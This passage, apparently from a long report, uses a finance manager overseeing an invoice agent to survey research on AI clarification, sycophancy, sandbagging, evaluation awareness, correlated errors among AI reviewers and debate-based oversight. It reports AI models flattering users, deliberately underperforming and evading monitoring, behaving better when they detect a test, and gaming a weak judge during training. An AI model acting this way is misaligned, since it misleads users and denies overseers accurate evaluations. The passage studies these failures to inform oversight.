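She doesn't have time to do that for everything. In the earlier example, both agents referred 100 invoices a month, which would take her more than eight hours at five minutes each. The well-calibrated agent had already got 68 of them right. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the answers put irrelevant material into the text the agent works from. The wording of a question also affects how long it takes to answer. "Is this invoice all right?" makes the manager repeat the whole check, while "The account number has changed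 since March. Did you approve that?" may take her a minute.

Telling an agent to ask when necessary doesn't reliably produce good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models given this instruction either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their alternative is reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first is higher if the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely. The second depends on whether the request was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask.

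Trinh and colleagues also trained a fairly small model on a version of their score. The model asked better questions and got better results, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announces more training that rewards models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Even so, Anthropic counts getting agents to pursue the goals their users want among the harder unsolved problems in building them. Solving it depends partly on agents knowing when to ask.

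### Fixed rules or the agent's judgement?

A rule such as "hold any payment to a changed bank account" works even if the agent has no doubts. The payment software can compare the new account number with the old one and hold the money until the manager replies. By contrast, Baum and colleagues' escalation trigger for new cases relies on the agent's judgement.

People often override fixed stopping rules. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach isn't stable by a set height, but the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews landed anyway in about 97 per cent of such cases. An agent may also ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that the surrounding software require confirmation for irreversible or far-reaching actions, and that the operating system block the most dangerous ones regardless of the model's output.

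Fixed rules work only if someone foresees the problem. A rule about bank accounts won't catch a supplier who bills twice, and a confirmation step for deleting files may not cover an agent that overwrites them. Fixed rules also stop harmless work. If five suppliers a month change banks for good reasons, the manager spends 25 minutes confirming the changes, which is worth it to prevent a $4,000 fraud. But if the rule covered every new supplier, rounded total and late delivery note, she would soon be doing the work the clerk used to do.

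So she should use enforced rules for the few actions that could cost a lot and are hard to reverse, and let the agent judge when to ask about less serious doubts. She can test that judgement by planting ten incomplete invoices a month. If the agent asks about nine of them and raises three needless questions elsewhere, its recall is 90 per cent and its precision 75 per cent. If it asks about only four after the vendor updates the model, she should add rules or check more invoices herself until it improves.

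## Does an agent show its real ability and its real opinion?

An agent that stops to ask when it is unsure may still give the finance manager poor answers to her own questions. If she asks whether a supplier's new price is fair, it might repeat the opinion her question implied. She might also test it on sample invoices before trusting it with payments, and learn little about how it will do the job. Managers have both problems with human staff too.

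### Why staff agree with the boss

Much office work has no objective measure, so a boss judges it against her own impression. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that this gives workers a reason to report what the boss already believes.

Suppose the manager wants to know a fair price for a pallet of custom packaging, which has no market price. She estimates $100 from her own enquiries and asks the clerk to research the price separately. To make sure he does it properly, she offers him a bonus of $1,000, less $10 for every dollar by which his figure differs from hers. If he doesn't know her figure, his best guess at it is his own estimate, so the bonus rewards careful work. But suppose he has heard her say $100, and his own estimate is $140. He earns $600 if he reports $140 and $1,000 if he reports $100.

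The manager loses information without realising it. If her estimate and the clerk's are each typically off by $30, and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two is typically off by about $21. If the clerk copies her figure, the average is still typically off by $30, but the manager feels surer of it because the two estimates agree.

If she paid him a flat wage instead, he would gain nothing by agreeing with her, but he would also gain nothing by doing the research. Prendergast showed that a firm may still do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that firms with this problem are likely to centralise more of their decisions.

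Sensible managers ask for a subordinate's view before giving their own, because a clerk can only conform to an opinion he knows about.

### How training can reward agreement

Someone who rates an AI model's answers but can't check them is in the manager's position. She will tend to favour answers that match her beliefs, which the model can often infer from her question.

Suppose users state a view on a series of yes-or-no questions and are right 80 per cent of the time. The model's own answers are right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. If the model gives its own answers, it agrees with the users on 74 per cent of the questions. If it always agrees with them, it is right only 80 per cent of the time. Training that rewards agreement would therefore make this model less accurate, even if it had no wish to please. Real raters also reward accuracy when they recognise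 it, which weakens the effect.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors found that five AI assistants tended to move towards whatever view the user expressed. Both human raters and the programs that companies train to imitate their ratings sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the influence of the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in routine tests and with a sample of users, although some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off.

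Users' ratings are a poor safeguard because people like sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some got a version that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and others got a version that didn't. Those who got the sycophantic version were more convinced afterwards that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more.

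### Are models more agreeable than people?

The same researchers found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that each writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

Reddit users may be an unusually tough standard, since arguing is the norm on the site. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, and they compared a chatbot with human advisers who were given similar instructions. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after a live text chat with either an OpenAI chatbot or another participant. The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for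 human advisers. Human advisers challenged the plan outright in only 3 per cent of chats, and the chatbot never did.

The chatbot was more agreeable than the human advisers, but they weren't very frank either, even though they were anonymous strangers with nothing to fear. A clerk whose boss sets his pay would probably agree with her more often than they did, so he would differ less from an agent.

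One result in this experiment casts doubt on the idea that a model has a "real opinion" to reveal. When Maier and colleagues asked the chatbot directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of about £37 to charity, close to the £36 that human advisers suggested. The human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same pool of participants, whereas the chatbot came to resemble them by adapting to each person it talked to.

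On factual questions, a model may have something more like a private opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity and found that sycophantic answers could arise when a late stage of processing overrode a correct answer the model had already reached. The clerk who works out $140 but reports $100 does something similar, though on purpose.

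People can often work out which colleagues flatter them, and about what. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that human flattery is deliberate and tied to a particular relationship, whereas a model's sycophancy comes from its training and applies across topics and users. If the finance manager and the head of purchasing disagree about a supplier, each could consult the same agent and conclude that it agrees with them. A clerk who told them both what they wanted to hear would risk being found out when the two talked to each other.

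Sycophantic advice can still be useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that the standard model was sycophantic, but that consulting it improved people's accuracy on average when a question had a correct answer. The model also tended to bring people's choices closer together, and making it more sycophantic weakened this effect. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's advice made no clear difference to how much people donated, even though they found the chatbot more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. The main danger is that the manager will count the agent's agreement as independent support.

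### When the manager objects

Suppose the agent rejects an invoice and the manager replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." She may only want it to look again. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes an earlier study by Laban and colleagues in which models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

People give way under pressure too. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard a whole group give an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of some lines went along with it about a third of the time. However, their pressure came from a group in the same room, while the models were responding to one sentence.

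Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models from five families to find where this behaviour originates. Some versions had completed only pretraining, and others had also had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. After a bare objection, the pretrained versions mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with later training abandoned correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly.

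Naming an alternative answer had a larger effect. When the user added "I think the answer is B" to the original question, models with later training switched from a correct answer to B in 12 to 52 per cent of cases. When the user said this after the model had answered, they switched in 61 to 100 per cent. Most models gave up confident answers about as often as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the remark as evidence would change its uncertain answers more often.

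Some deference is reasonable. Even the pretrained models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger with a record of being wrong, as a sensible employee would. Yao and colleagues also had the models answer with a single letter, so the models could not reason about the objection before replying.

Thinking time makes a large difference to how well models respond to a challenge. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small models' answers to multiple-choice questions and counted both the wrong answers they corrected and the right ones they abandoned. One model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers when it had to keep its reply very short and 43 per cent when it could write at length. Overall, the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with short replies, a difference that could have been due to chance, and raised it by 5.7 points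 with long ones.

Whether an objection helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when challenged, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. Accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)·*c* − *a·k*,

so challenging every answer helps only if *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, *c* was 43.2 per cent and *k* was 13.6 per cent, which puts the break-even point at 76 per cent. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 answers if those two rates stayed the same.

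| Right before the challenge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 216 | 68 | +148 |
| 660 | 147 | 90 | +57 |
| 750 | 108 | 102 | +6 |
| 900 | 43 | 122 | −79 |

An invoice agent should be right far more often than this. Suppose it gets 392 of 400 invoices right and the manager questions every decision. At these rates, it would correct three or four of its eight errors and abandon about 53 correct decisions. On a set of easier science questions, the same model abandoned only 3.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected nearly half of its wrong ones. At those rates, the invoice agent would still correct only about four errors and introduce about 14 new ones. The manager would do better to question only the decisions she has some reason to doubt.

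Larger models may be better at resisting wrong suggestions, but a plausible argument can still persuade recent ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer to an exercise. Two reduced models' performance by 7 and 11 per cent. The third, which included a mistaken justification written by another model, reduced it by 34 per cent. The models that were best at the exercises weren't much better at resisting the suggestions. This matters for firms that have one agent review another's reasoning, and for the finance manager, who can write a persuasive paragraph in support of a mistaken view.

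### Asking in a way that gets an honest answer

As with a clerk, the manager can ask an agent "What would be a fair price for this packaging?" before she mentions her own figure. With an agent, she can also open two new sessions and write in one that the price looks high and in the other that it looks reasonable. If the agent agrees with her both times, she can't use its answers to judge the price.

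Telling an agent not to flatter the manager is less dependable. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how far six models' answers shifted when a question's wording leaned one way or the other. An instruction to avoid sycophancy reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. When the models were told to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, the shift fell almost to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. The software company could build that step into the invoice agent so that she wouldn't have to remember it.

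The persona that designers give an agent also matters. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that a model with an "objective" persona was right 81.9 per cent of the time at the end of a series of challenges, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for a strongly sycophantic one. But the ordinary version was about as likely as the sycophantic ones to praise a piece of work more warmly once the user said they liked it. An agent that keeps its correct answers when challenged may therefore still overpraise the manager's draft budget.

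Developers can reduce sycophancy in training, but they may overcorrect. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to reply in an excessively discouraging or moralising tone. Overcorrection is a problem because criticism of every proposal is as uninformative as constant approval. Progress also varies between models. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more likely to follow standing instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

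### Holding back at work

Workers may also have reasons to hide how much they can do. Suppose the clerk can process 450 invoices a month if he works flat out. His target is 400, he earns $1 for each invoice above it, and the manager sets each month's target at the number he processed the month before. If he works flat out in January, he earns an extra $50, but from February he has to work just as hard to meet the new target of 450, and he earns no bonus. He may well decide to process 400 and forgo the $50.

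The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this problem, known as the ratchet effect, in 1980. It was familiar from the Soviet Union, where factories that beat the plan could expect a higher target the following year. A manager can reduce the effect by promising to keep the target fixed for a long time, if her staff believe her.

An invoice agent doesn't get tired and has no bonus to lose, so a higher target gives it no obvious reason to slow down. If a model did sandbag, it would more likely be because of what happens after a test. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and may restrict or retrain a model that scores too high. A model with a goal that retraining would frustrate could protect that goal by scoring low. *Propensities Please* (2026) sets up such a case by telling a model that its goal is to help as many users as possible, and that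 its developer will modify it so that it can no longer help them if it scores high. A developer might also want a low score, because it could then sell the model with fewer restrictions.

### Do models sandbag without being told to?

The clearest experimental results come from models that researchers instructed to underperform. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and co-authors told leading models of the time, including GPT-4, to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while still answering ordinary questions well. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. These experiments show that models can deliberately underperform, but give little evidence of whether they would do it unasked.

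A weaker kind of prompting describes the consequences of the test result without ordering the model to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used text designed to make models as aware as possible of being tested and of what the result might lead to. Models underperformed in response, except on coding tasks, where they wrote in their chain of thought that they intended to do badly and then produced code that worked. The researchers suggest that code has to run, which makes it harder to turn the intention into a poor result. Because they had searched for text with a strong effect, the result doesn't show how often models would react this way to ordinary documents.

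There is less evidence of unprompted sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Alexander Meinke and co-authors in which some models underperformed on an arithmetic test without being told to, after coming across a document that linked high scores to the loss of their arithmetic ability. The researchers had planted the document. Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1. This is only partly reassuring because, as *Propensities Please* observes, an investigator has to know what a model can do to tell that it has underperformed.

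Psychologists look for scores worse than chance to catch people who fake a loss of memory or skill. On a 100-question test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only ten right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, since a guesser would score that low less than once in a thousand tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this method on small models that researchers had told to underperform. The models tended to favour options in particular positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks option C would score about 25, as a guesser would, so the method wouldn't detect that it was underperforming.

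Developers can also add random noise to a model's weights, which normally makes it worse but can disrupt deliberate underperformance and so reveal hidden ability. The finance manager can't do this to a rented model, but she has less need to. An agent that hid some of its ability while processing invoices would waste her time, and she would notice if a rival product did better. Covert sandbagging is a much greater danger for developers and governments that rely on test scores to decide whether a model is safe to release.

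### Hard tasks and easy ones

An agent can also give a misleading picture of its ability without holding anything back. A manager can test a clerk on something difficult, such as reconciling a year's accounts, and assume he can do the simpler parts of the job, such as reading a date. It is less safe to assume that an AI model that passes a difficult test can also do simpler tasks.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

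The same five models scored 100 per cent when they needed to succeed only once in four tries, so they had the ability to answer but didn't use it consistently. The gap between occasional and consistent success was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least reliable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

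These figures overstate how often models fail at simple work in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. People get easy questions wrong too. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning problems and trick questions. Its creators have crossed out their earlier claim that people did better than every AI model.

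Even so, a small failure rate matters when a job has many simple steps. If an agent gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time. The finance manager should be especially careful with delivery notes, which often arrive as photographs or crumpled scans. An agent that can explain a complicated tax rule may still misread a tick box on a delivery note.

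### Probation and track records

A manager normally gives a new clerk a trial period, then gives him more authority if he does well. She assumes that his good work on some tasks is a guide to his work on others, and that he will keep working the same way after the trial.

Because an agent's ability can be uneven, doing well on one task is weaker evidence that it will do well on others. Suppose the manager checks 300 invoices and finds no mistakes, which would normally suggest an error rate below one in a hundred. But 270 had typed delivery notes and only 30 had scanned ones, so the error rate for scanned notes could still be nearly one in ten. She should keep a separate record for each kind of document and raise the agent's payment limit only for the kinds it has handled well. She could be less strict with a human clerk, because someone who reads typed notes accurately can usually read scanned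 ones too.

People often behave differently after a trial period than they did during it. Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn found in 2005 that new employees at a large Italian bank took more days off once their three-month probation ended and they became harder to dismiss.

A model can also behave differently when it has reason to think someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34 per cent of runs. Adding an opening line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

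Anthropic's own audits had broadly similar results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the company's reviewers judged that Claude Mythos 5.2's belief that it was in a test had influenced a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse. For Claude Sonnet 5, the company reported only modest effects on behaviour so far, although the model could largely tell tests from real use.

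The finance manager therefore shouldn't announce a probation period in the agent's instructions. Her test invoices should have realistic names and amounts, and she should keep slipping them in after she raises the agent's limit.

The manager also needs to know which model did the work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the company's own apps automatically sent requests flagged by Fable's safety filters to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry but not in the answer, so people evaluating Fable had to search the logs to find out which answers came from it. If the invoice agent's software makes similar substitutions, she could raise one model's payment limit because of work that another model did.

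## Can a second reviewer or a weaker supervisor check an agent's work?

The finance manager can't predict from her tests how the invoice agent will handle every later payment, so she may want a second opinion before the firm sends the money. Her firm already requires a second signature on its largest payments. Another AI agent could sign off on every payment for much less than a second clerk would cost. As with two clerks, the second check adds little if both agents make the same mistakes.

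### When a second signature helps

Two reviewers' misses may be neither unrelated nor identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁·*p*₂ + *ρ*·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

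If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of false invoices and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, both will miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were unrelated. The second reviewer then catches only about a third of the false invoices the first missed.

The manager could look for reviewers who differ more. If the correlation fell to 0.4, both would miss the same 4.6 per cent. But she might do better with more accurate reviewers. If each missed only 5 per cent and the correlation stayed at 0.6, both would miss the same 3.1 per cent.

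Human reviewers share mistakes too. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in 1986 in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without working together. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two clerks at one firm also share a trainer, a deadline and a boss, which is one reason companies use outside auditors.

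### Do models make the same mistakes?

Developers train their models on overlapping text and by similar methods, so the models may make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models shared many errors even when different companies had built them.

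A model that makes the same mistakes as another will also mark them as correct. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had known answers, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. All nine judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Human recruiters have a comparable bias towards candidates who know the same things as they do.

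More recent studies have tried to measure how much a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*φ*)

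independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. By the same measure, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. So people were roughly twice as independent as models, although clerks who share an office may be less independent than people drawn from a large pool of strangers.

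Using a second agent from a different company may do little to prevent shared mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as which company made it.

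Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17. No method of choosing or voting among their answers could therefore get more than 94.8 per cent of the problems right.

The evidence that models favour their own work is less clear. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of this bias. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured themselves, nine marked themselves down and three did neither. The finance manager can't assume a bias in either direction, so she needs to test a reviewing agent on invoices whose correct answers she already knows.

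She can also find some shared errors without knowing the answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. If two models both accept that the delivery note matches the order and that it doesn't, they must share an error. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. The check gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, and the true number may be much higher.

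### Agents that review other agents

Most of the evidence on AI reviewers comes from programming, where researchers can check the work by running tests. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model wrote a solution to each of 116 programming problems, and either the same model or a different one reviewed it before submission, without running the code. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6 per cent of the problems alone, 84.5 per cent when it reviewed its own drafts and 89.7 per cent when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. When Claude wrote the drafts, no reviewer improved on its work.

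A strong reviewer can help, and even a second look by the same model may be worth having, but reviewers did much worse on changes to real software projects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent models 2,180 finished pieces of work to accept or reject. Agents had submitted all of them as complete, but half were wrong. On average, the reviewers were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Seven models accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong work. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct work.

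These cases were difficult because an agent had already looked at each incorrect piece of work and judged it finished, but they are also the cases for which a manager wants a second reviewer.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6 per cent of runs but identified the fault in only 56.2 per cent. In one task, every model approved a faulty line because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the line was meant to do. An invoice marked "delivery confirmed by warehouse" might similarly persuade both an agent and the agent reviewing its work. The reviewing agent should therefore get the warehouse's own record rather than the first agent's summary of it.

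A reviewer that can run code may not test the code it was given. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a reviewing agent with permission to run programs accepted none of 157 faulty ones but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program, not the one submitted.

Outside information about an error helps an agent more than another opinion does. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the last. The agents completed about 95 per cent of individual requests but only 51 per cent of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes that nobody had noticed. When they were told after each failed request that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work, they completed 59 per cent of the chains. For the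 two models tested this way, naming the failed test once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. In the invoice job, a supplier who complains that an account is unpaid provides this kind of information, and the manager should pass on the details instead of only telling the agent to look again.

### Supervising work you couldn't do

The finance manager can compare an invoice with an order herself. But she might also ask an agent to work out the customs duty on a new line of imports. She doesn't know customs law, so she could read the answer carefully and still not know whether it was right.

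Managers have long supervised human specialists whose work they can't check themselves. A hospital director may not be able to judge a surgeon's technique, and few chief executives could check their company's tax return. They rely on other signs that the work is good, but each is less reliable than it seems.

A manager can judge a customs adviser partly by his credentials. The exams he has passed are evidence of his ability, and the risk of losing his licence gives him a reason to be careful. An agent's benchmark scores are evidence only of its ability.

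Managers also ask other specialists for a second opinion, but this works less well than people expect, even among humans. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and co-authors sent medical journal reviewers a paper containing nine deliberate major errors, and the reviewers found fewer than three on average. The manager could get opinions on her customs question from five models in five minutes, but if they share a misreading of the tariff, their agreement will make her more confident in the mistake. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason.

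Finally, a manager can wait and judge the work by its results. If customs officers query one adviser's declarations much more often than another's, she has grounds to change advisers without understanding the law. But an audit may come years later, and judging by results can distort the work. David Dranove and co-authors found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals avoided sicker patients, who did worse as a result.

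The number of people who can check specialist work may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become expert partly by doing routine work, so firms that automate junior jobs will have fewer experienced reviewers later. The finance manager can spot a false invoice because she used to process invoices, which her successor may never have done.

### Critique and debate

Critique is the simplest of several methods of scalable oversight. One model does the work, and another points out specific faults. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. The supervisor still has to check each reported fault, because critics also invent faults.

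Debate adds an opponent. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, and in its basic form it works like this:

1. Two equally capable models each defend a different answer to the same question.
2. They take turns to argue, and each can attack what the other has written.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either of them, picks a winner.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner earns a reward and the loser a penalty.

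The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose the duty calculation has 40 steps and one is false. The manager can't check all 40, but the opposing model can point her to step 17, where the first model classed a paddling pool as sports equipment, and she then only has to read one note in the tariff to check it.

Debate can fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument so tangled that even its opponent can't find the false step. Theorists have designed versions of debate that guard against this and proved that these versions work under certain assumptions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in such proofs the verifier is an algorithm that needs only a few human judgements. A real manager does the checking herself and may make mistakes.

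Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2023 Julian Michael and co-authors had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read, with help from human debaters who could quote from the stories. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and co-authors also found gains in 2024 when AI debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. But when Zachary Kenton and co-authors gave the judge the same information as the debaters that year, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Part of the earlier benefit probably came from the quotations.

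*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates without hidden texts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in short turns about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic airliners. The researchers chose claims that about half of the human judges would initially get wrong. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Hearing from a single adviser, assigned to argue for one side, made no clear difference. A weighted vote among several judges did best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

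People changed their minds in the right direction more often than the wrong one, which is encouraging. But 57.6 per cent is not far above a coin toss, and a manager couldn't safely file a customs declaration on that basis. Weaker AI judges mostly failed to improve. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance.

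*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results vary so much. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model of each pair as judge. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The manager could therefore save money by asking a second model for just its most serious objection and spending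 her time checking that.

Debate may be more useful in training, where a model has many chances to learn how to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They then trained the same model to play both solver and critic, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without it and 77.3 when they trained the solver on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic than without it.

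The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit also prevents the critic from explaining a complicated fault. They could measure this only because the mathematics problems had known answers, which a firm using debate on customs law would not have.

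### Smaller tasks and weaker teachers

Another approach is to split a task until a person can judge each piece. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books this way. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. A person could check any step without reading the book. Some of the final summaries were good, but they often read like lists of events, and people who had read the books usually rated them below summaries written by humans.

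Splitting a task hides faults that can't be seen in any single piece. Suppose a supplier divides a $12,000 job into three invoices of $4,000 to stay under the agent's $5,000 limit. Each invoice passes every check, and only someone who looks at all three together will see the problem.

Developers might instead train a strong model on their own imperfect judgements. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced a way to study this, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The stronger model was often more accurate than the weak one. One explanation is that the stronger model had already learned a good deal about the task, and training on the labels brought out this knowledge without passing on every error.

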